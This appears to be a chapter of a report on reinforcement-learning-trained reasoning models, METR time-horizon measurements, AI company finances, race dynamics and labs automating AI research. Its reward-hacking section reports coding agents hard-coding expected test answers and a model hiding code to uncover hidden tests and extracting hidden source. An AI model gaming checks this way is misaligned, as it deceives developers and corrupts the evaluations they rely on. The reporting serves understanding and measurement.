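Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, first applied this training to a model that had only learned to predict text, without giving it worked solutions written by people. The training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school pupils,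 from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question several times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. The first published version of the results reported a single-answer score of 71.0%, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) calls comparable to o1.

R1-Zero's answers grew during training from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it started using the word "wait" much more often as it reconsidered a step. Nobody had written examples of this for it to copy. Training made checking more common because it led to more right answers.

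The original model must already have had some of these abilities, because an attempt has to succeed before training can reinforce it. Guo and colleagues similarly concluded that the way to bring out such models' potential was to supply hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute, with few human-labeled examples. Developers can buy more of all three of these inputs.

R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed English and Chinese and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek fixed much of this in R1 with further training on examples and human preferences. It also trained smaller models on R1's solutions, which worked better than training them with the same reinforcement learning. One expensive training run could therefore improve a range of cheaper products.

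### From answers to agents

The same training can teach a model to act. For a coding agent, an attempt goes like this:

1. The model receives a task, such as a bug report, and a copy of the project's code.
2. It writes a command, perhaps to open a file or run a test.
3. A program carries out the command and adds the result to the text in front of the model.
4. The model writes its next command, and continues until it submits a repair.
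5. Tests on the repaired code set the reward, and training makes the whole sequence of commands more or less likely.

The formula for the advantage stays the same, but each reward now applies to a hundred commands, some of them useless. A useless command in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the command that found the bug. Over many attempts these errors average out, because the useful command appears more often in the successful ones.

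Time is a harder problem. A computer can compare two numbers almost instantly, but a software project's tests may take minutes. At ten minutes each, testing R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have taken one machine about 101 years. For that reason, DeepSeek did little of this training on software engineering, and R1 was not much better at software engineering than the company's earlier model. Guo and colleagues proposed running the tests in the background while training continued. They also thought it would not be hard to build an environment where a model could practise using tools. By 2026 developers were buying thousands of such environments, and coding agents could work through long tasks by themselves.

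### Passing the test without doing the job

A model trained this way learns whatever the checker rewards, which may differ from what the developer wanted. Exploiting the difference is called reward hacking. A heuristic in EURISKO did this in the early 1980s by getting itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that miscalculates the day of the week, and the tests check three dates. Of 16 attempts, one repairs the calculation, and three leave it broken but add lines that return the expected answers for those dates. All four pass, so each gets an advantage of +1.73, and three-quarters of the reinforcement goes to cheating. If honest repairs are harder to find than shortcuts, more training could make the agent worse at the job while its score rises.

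Better tests help, but a more capable model is better at finding their gaps. METR (2026) found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it was supposed to pass without seeing them. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR cautions that a model's instructions and the wording of a task can also affect how often the model cheats.

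DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score reasoning, because it had seen models learn to exploit such scorers during long training. It had no alternative for general requests, so it scored those with a neural network trained on human preferences, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Tasks without a reliable checker therefore get less reinforcement learning.

### Measuring agents in human hours

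An examination score says little about how large a job an agent can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring it by how long the same job takes a person. METR's method, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, it counts as a four-hour task.
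2. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve has the form

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^k

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. METR first put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, compares with those of earlier models. Together they imply that k is about 0.81. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 66% chance on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task.

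The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time the work takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR timed were new to each project, as a freelancer would be, and spent part of the time finding their way around, so an experienced employee would need less than two hours for the same work.

The 50% is also an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the last group.

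### The trend and the shortage of long tasks

The estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the last, which is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
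| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought this was much too low.

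From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every 196 days, a 3.6-fold increase per year. Among models from 2024 onwards, it doubled every 89 days, about a 17-fold increase per year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar acceleration in three of four measures of ability, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the acceleration, because developers changed several things at about the same time, including how long models reason before answering.

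The intervals in the table widen because METR has few tasks that the newest models fail. Its January 2026 set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing one task could have changed the figure for Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

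Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, over 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, when it left them out. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the timings could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

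A doubling may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise from GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, to o1, at about 40, may have required little improvement in ability, but the later rise was beyond this easier range.

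*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), uses longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

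### Half the time or four times in five

GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Which figure matters to a company depends on how serious a failure would be. If a test can show in a minute whether a repair works, an agent that succeeds half the time may be very useful. But one of the main researchers behind the measure wrote for METR (2026) that some jobs are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

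Nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon. Doing so would require about 300 varied tasks in each band of length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to solve, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Even the 80% figure depends partly on the fitted curve, which has too few parameters to follow the two reliability levels separately.

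### Work without a clear score

METR's tasks are easy to check automatically, and developers can train on similar ones, so success on them might be weak evidence that a system can do other work. DeepSeek's results allow a fairly direct test of this, because Guo and colleagues measured R1 before and after a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
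| AIME mathematics | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The training improved the model's results on exam questions well beyond mathematics and code, so the model had learned something more general than how to solve those two kinds of problem. Exam questions still have right answers, however, and the results were mixed on two tests of open-ended requests, where another AI model judges which of two replies is better. One score rose a little and the other fell. Both scores rose sharply in the last stage, after DeepSeek added training on general requests and preferences. The judging models may also give higher scores to a pleasing style, which better reasoning would not necessarily improve.

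Later evidence is also mixed. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their training on this setup, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, which a fix can pass even if no maintainer would accept it.

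The November update includes jobs that require judgment. In one, models design new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers grade them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgment is improving, but these results can't show whether training on checkable problems is responsible.

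Figures from inside the companies suggest that the gap is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison relies on estimates for models that METR had not measured directly, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. The result is a good reason not to equate a week-long horizon with a week of an employee's work, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the trend itself.

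### Proofs that people had not found

Models can now surpass the best people on problems where a checker exists. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and people had proved it in three dimensions only the year before. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and a day later it was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out, followed in November.

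These results show that language models can do more than their training text demonstrates, since nobody had written these proofs down before. A model that learns from checked attempts can surpass its human examples, as AlphaGo did through self-play, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. For link three, this means that AI may be able to solve research problems that no person has solved.

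The proofs are weaker evidence of general ability because mathematicians had already chosen the problems, stated them exactly and agreed on what would count as a solution. A list of successes also leaves out the problems the models failed to solve, so it doesn't give a success rate to compare with a time horizon.

Some AI research, such as speeding up kernels, can be checked in the same way as these problems. Choosing a training method for the next large model is harder to check, because small experiments may favor the wrong method and a full test uses compute the company needs for something else.

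## Why companies keep going (2019–2026)

By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that donations would not pay for the compute its research needed. That March it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their profit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the OpenAI non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July and became OpenAI's supplier of cloud computing.

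The cap lasted six years. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares, and Microsoft held about 27% of the company. By then OpenAI had a serious competitor in Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI's valuation for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic published a prospectus on 26 October and sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, above its planned range of $70–78. Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, calls the sale the largest in history.

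OpenAI's founding donors gave about $130 million in total. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its prospectus, about a thousand times as much. Its investors want a return, but the people who run these companies also have other reasons to continue.

### Tools that help to build the next tool

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $4.6 billion in 2025. The quarterly figures for 2026 come from its amended prospectus, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail.

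| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 132% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

In *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, Parekh (2026) credits this growth to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and Claude Cowork, a similar product for office work. Customers can save money by using these products. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that they can do an hour-long coding task for about $0.30, while a person would charge $30. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, and about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the year.

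Usage-based pricing also favours agents over simple chatbots. In 2025, 83% of Anthropic's revenue depended on how much customers used its models, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). An agent that works on a program all night uses a model far more than a person who asks a question and reads the answer, so a company can sell more usage by making its agents able to work alone for longer.

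A company that sells a coding agent can use it to help build the next version, which most companies can't do with their products. By mid-2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products, up from a few per cent before Claude Code's first release in February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*. The share of code a model writes is a poor measure of research progress, but it shows that the product and the research tool are largely the same.

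Using their own tools for research changes which investments make sense for AI developers. Suppose a better coding agent would cost $1 billion to develop and bring in $900 million. An ordinary software company would not build it, but an AI developer would if the agent also saved its own researchers more than $100 million worth of work. Even a developer that cares only about automating research can sell the tool to cover 90% of its cost. Developers can then spend revenue on more compute for the next model, an effect Todd calls a flywheel.

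### Compute bills that only growth can pay

Anthropic's first prospectus listed roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy or rent compute. The amended version, filed a week later, listed $895.4 billion in total commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

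The payments are spread over many years, but $895.4 billion is about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about a sixth of the total. It can pay only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep supplying the difference.

Anthropic had a practical reason to sign long contracts for compute. It was short of compute and rented some at short notice, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter and accounts for much of that quarter's loss. Long contracts are cheaper (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but they take away a company's freedom to slow down. Suppose a developer sells $70 billion of AI a year and has contracted for $60 billion of compute. If a rival releases a better model and takes a fifth of its sales, the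 developer's remaining $56 billion won't cover the compute. It could have bought a fifth less compute if it hadn't signed the contracts, but now its best hope is to quickly release a better model than the rival's.

A developer can partly escape this trap by reselling compute it doesn't need. For example, Anthropic has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 from SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*). But if demand for AI fell everywhere, developers would all be trying to sell their spare compute at once.

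### Fear of a rival's lead

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the first prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The prospectus also lists recursive self-improvement among the safety risks.

The fear makes sense if the loop works. Suppose two companies each take a year to develop a model, and each new model makes the next one 20% quicker to develop. Company A is six months ahead of company B, and both follow the same schedule, so B stays six months behind. But after five rounds, a new model takes under four months, so A's six-month lead has grown from half a model to one and a half. B falls further behind in ability even though it works as fast as A did. If development times did not shrink,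 B would stay half a model behind, a gap it could tolerate.

So far, no company's lead has lasted. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead in June because it had focused early on business customers, but warned that this lead could be fleeting because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI. Anthropic struggled against OpenAI over the summer. Mowshowitz thinks this was because customers disliked several of Anthropic's new models and OpenAI's were impressive.

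Companies also compete for the resources they need to build AI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes the race to list on the stock market first as a contest for chips, data centres and staff. Few people can lead the training of a very large model, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them pay worth more than $100 million. Researchers also care about what they work on and how much compute they get, so a company that gave up the most ambitious work might lose the people it needs for its ordinary products.

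The chance to work on self-improving AI has become a way to attract researchers. OpenAI has been hiring researchers to develop such systems safely, and in May 2026 it sponsored a conference on self-improving AI that drew people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, The Information reports. It is hard to say how much the work itself attracts researchers, because those who move for it usually get a large pay rise as well.

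### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then all at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied what fear of a rival does to safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Their model has four rules:

1. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety effort, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every useful precaution).
2. Precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI.
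3. That AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.
4. A team values a safe win of its own at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. The number e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose company A has a capability of 0.8 and company B has 0.5, both know this, and e is 0.5. If A took every precaution, as it would like to, its score would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and B could beat it with a safety effort just under 0.7. B would prefer this, because a nearly 70% chance of its own safe win is worth almost 0.7 to it, while A's certain safe win is worth only 0.5.

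So A has to cut its safety effort until B no longer wants to overtake. If A's effort is s, B needs an effort just below s − 0.3 to win. Winning is then worth about s − 0.3 to B, and letting A win is worth 0.5s. These are equal when s = 0.6, so A chooses that level and wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety effort is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

| A's lead | Enmity (e) | A's safety effort | Chance of disaster |
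|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

In this example, the threat of B building its AI is enough to make A cut corners, even though B never builds it and nobody is reckless or misinformed.

More companies usually make things worse, because the leader tends to have a smaller lead. If each company's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two companies and a sixth with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information increases the danger. With two companies and e = 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% when both capabilities are public. It falls to 50% when neither company knows even its own capability, because neither can see how close the race is. Real developers are closer to the public case, since they publish their test scores within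 hours of releasing a model.

The result depends heavily on the rule that there is one prize and one winner. Several companies sell AI tools profitably and the best model changes every few months, so the rule doesn't fit that market. It fits much better if self-improvement lets a small lead grow until nobody can catch up. So companies can end up in a race because they believe the fourth link of the argument, whether or not it is true.

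Some precautions slow a team down, such as months of testing before release, but others improve the product. A coding agent that doesn't cheat on its tests is both safer and easier to sell, so companies will work on that kind of safety however intense the race is.

Losing may also matter less to real companies than to the rivals in the model, because real companies hold shares in one another and supply one another. Google competes with Anthropic, but it also holds Anthropic shares and has a contract to sell it about $121 billion of cloud computing. These would partly compensate Google if Anthropic won. Finally, the companies in the model cannot agree to slow down. Such an agreement would help both of them in the two rows of the table where e is 0.5. When e is 1, B would gain nothing from one, because it values a safe win for A no more than a disaster.

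### The careful developer in front

Anthropic's founders say they are in the race partly to make it safer. The argument is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for a careful developer to build it first, and that slowing down alone would let someone else take the lead. According to Parameter, Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could increase the danger if less careful rivals used it to catch up. Fortune (2026) reports that the company would support a pause only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms.

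The race model gives this argument only limited support. Suppose a third company, C, joins A and B because it wants the race to end well. Its capability is 0.9, so it leads A by 0.1, and with e at 0.5 it can make a safety effort of only 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%, even though the most careful company is now in front. C's good intentions make no difference, because its safety effort depends on how much A minds losing. To keep the chance of disaster at 40%, C would need a capability of 1.1. In this model, a careful company does more good in second place, where it can let the leader put more effort into safety.

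The model leaves out other things a careful leader could do. Such a leader could invent precautions that slow development less and share them with its competitors, or use its position to persuade governments to set rules for every company. Whether Anthropic has made the race safer depends on how much of this it has done and how much its competition has sped up OpenAI and Google.

Anthropic's legal structure gives it some room to put safety before profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to go faster, but they can decline to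 buy its shares the next time it raises money, and its compute bills may well mean it needs more. Anthropic once promised to hold back powerful models, but it has already dropped that promise for cases where rivals are about to match them.

### The United States and China

China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 persuaded many Americans that the race with China was close, and that July the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*.

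This rivalry raises e. An American executive might regard losing to another American company as a disappointment and losing to a Chinese company as close to a catastrophe. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and it promises to work with free societies to prevent this (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An executive who believes this will accept more risk to stay ahead of China than to stay ahead of an American competitor.

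The motive is also convenient for companies, because they can use it to argue against any limit that applies in only one country. They would probably race without it. Someone quoted in Scientific American about a pause said that, even leaving China aside, Elon Musk would never slow down. And patriotism has not kept Anthropic and the US government on good terms. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic gave up government customers to keep those two limits, which suggests that it sometimes puts its principles ahead of sales.

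### Companies funded to build the loop directly

Some newer companies have skipped the first step in the argument, selling tools to customers. Recursive Superintelligence, run by the AI researcher Richard Socher, has raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion to build AI that improves itself. GV, a main investor and the venture arm of Google's parent company, sums up the idea in its statement *Recursive Superintelligence* as "AI is code, and now AI can code." The system is supposed to find its own weaknesses, write its own tests and rewrite its own program. The first goal is for it to have the ability of "50,000 PhDs" and to work on AI research before anything else. Co-founder Jeff Clune and four employees helped write the Darwin Gödel Machine paper.

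A system that writes its own tests could improve steadily on tests that measure nothing useful, which would be another form of reward hacking. Recursive Superintelligence also has little money by the standards of the field. Garfinkle reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on compute for research and model development in the first half of 2026. At that rate, Recursive Superintelligence's $650 million would last 12 days. The company can compete only if its methods need far less compute or if it raises much more money.

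Ricursive Intelligence, a separate company despite the name, has raised $300 million for AI tools that design AI chips. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, led the work on AlphaChip at Google. Selling these tools is a safer business, since chip companies will pay for better ones even if they never lead to self-improving AI. It is also a slower route to self-improvement, because new chips take so long to reach data centres. A third company, Inherent, has raised $50 million to pursue recursive self-improvement.

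These three have raised about $1 billion between them. Companies that already sell AI are therefore doing most of the work on building self-improving AI, and they fund it with money from their customers and shareholders.

### What pulls the other way

Many customers want a tool that behaves the same way every day. Suppose an insurer uses a model to draft claim letters and has spent three months checking the results. If the developer replaces the model, the insurer has to check again, so it might prefer to keep the old one for years. But this preference limits only what the developer sells, and its researchers can use a new, less predictable model while it continues to offer insurers the old one.

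Liability ought to make companies careful, since courts can make them pay for harm, but it works less well for the largest accidents. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so precautions costing $3 billion would be worth it for society. But the developer can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it saves money by skipping the precautions. Insurance would not fill the gap. Anthropic tells investors that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

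Reputation has a more immediate effect. Anthropic warns investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could harm its reputation however the court case ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra guarantees. A company with thousands of large customers has a lot to lose from one bad incident. But only what outsiders find out about can damage a company's reputation, and much of the work on self-improvement happens inside the laboratory.

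A lead is worth less when competitors can copy it cheaply. One way is to train a smaller model on a better model's answers. DeepSeek did this with its own R1, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it had found signs of DeepSeek doing it with OpenAI's models. Other companies publish models that anyone can run, which forces prices down. Because of price cuts and discounts, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion instead of $6.0 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. Garfinkle thinks AI could become a commodity, like fuel or grain, that buyers choose mainly on price.

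Suppose a new model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month until competitors match it. If that takes a year, the developer makes a profit of $3 billion. If it takes four months, the developer loses $1 billion and has reason to hesitate before building the next model. But imitation can also speed up development, because a developer whose model will be out of date in four months needs the next one quickly. Automating its research is one way to make new models faster and cheaper. If the developer can cut the cost to $1 billion, it makes a profit of $1 billion in the same four months.

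### Whether the talk is marketing

On 4 June 2026, three days after confidentially filing for its share sale, Anthropic published a report arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The State of Brand, a marketing publication, does not believe the timing was a coincidence. It argues that a good chatbot company in a crowded market isn't worth nearly $1 trillion, but a company with a self-reinforcing advantage might be. Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a self-improvement "hype train".

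In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's people have an interest in being believed, and Clark owns part of the company, whose value depends on such forecasts.

Companies' spending does not prove that they expect AI to improve itself. Anthropic's $9.7 billion in spending shows that it is serious about building better models, but it would need them to keep its customers even if nobody there expected a self-improvement loop. The investment in Recursive Superintelligence is stronger evidence, because the company has no established product that could repay investors if self-improvement fails. But some investors may just hope to sell their shares to more optimistic buyers.

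The prospectus is better evidence, because a company that misleads investors in one can face lawsuits. But investors can also sue over a risk the company left out, so lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of, and a warning about self-improvement may only show that they were thorough. A statement about the business plan is harder to explain as legal caution. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger of its technology in the prospectus and tries to sound like a normal company, which is also harder to explain that way. If companies talked about danger mainly to sell shares, the prospectus would probably contain more of that talk.

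The amended version adds one fairly specific disclosure, that Anthropic expects it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Meeting that definition would please some investors, but it would also bring extra safety requirements, which a company has little reason to invite just to promote itself.

The marketing objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt the companies' dates and percentages, which come from people with shares to sell, but a weak reason to doubt that they are trying to build self-improving AI, since they have told investors so, hired for it and organised their products around it. A company can also exaggerate its progress while trying to build such a system, and if its story raises $650 million, it can spend that money on chips and researchers whatever the investors' reasons for believing it.

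## Leading labs make automated AI research a goal (October 2025–September 2026)

In October 2025, OpenAI set dates for handing parts of its research to AI. According to The Information, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company expected to have systems working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028. Outsiders could hold the company to these dates, although OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

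### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target. It defines a "research intern" as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. For example, a researcher who had decided to study learning speed might ask it to train forty small models with different settings and find out which learned fastest. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the 2028 system would set its own research questions. The second target therefore requires the ability to choose what to study, as well as more skill at carrying out research tasks.

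OpenAI's definition sets no threshold, such as a share of tasks the system must complete, but the company supports its announcement with several measurements. At the start of the year, its median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. The agents' total running time has exceeded the researchers' working time since June, and by mid-August it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday.

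A workday here is eight hours, so 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. OpenAI measured how long agents ran, not what they produced, although Kahn describes the figure as more than three days of research output. So an agent that works on a bug all night and fails adds far more to the total than one that fixes it in ten minutes.

The number of experiments per active experimenter in August was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's compute grew significantly over the same period, so its researchers might have run more experiments anyway. The extra experiments may also be less valuable. If an agent can prepare an experiment in a few minutes rather than a day, a researcher has less reason to choose carefully and may as well try doubtful ideas too.

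Task success is more direct evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. From January to July, the success rate generally rose at several levels of difficulty. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, so the true rate is lower if those were mostly the messier jobs.

More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Real interns need help too, so this is compatible with OpenAI's claim. But the need for help limits how much time a researcher saves, because someone has to notice when the agent has gone wrong. Tasks lasting a few days probably need more help, since OpenAI found that steering mattered more as tasks became more complex.

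Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. His preference is some evidence of the model's ability because he would have to live with a bad choice, but he works for the company that sells it. His comparison also leaves out the main reason to hire interns, which is that some become researchers. A lab that stops hiring them could run short of people able to direct its AI agents.

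OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures. Agents provided much more technical help and monitoring of training runs during 2026, but did very little high-level planning.

### Anthropic's code and its speed tests

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June just after the company filed for its share sale, contains similar figures. One is Claude's share of the code merged into the company's products, which the previous section gave as more than 80%. The share is measured in lines, so a hundred lines of routine code count a hundred times as much as a one-line change that fixes a failing training run. It also doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

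The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. If Anthropic would never have given an engineer four years to fix those errors, the fixes were worth less to it than four years of work.

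More code also means more to review. If everybody writes eight times as much, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need the whole working day. Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, and Claude now checks each proposed change before it can go in. The company estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. That is useful, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the check would still have missed most of them.

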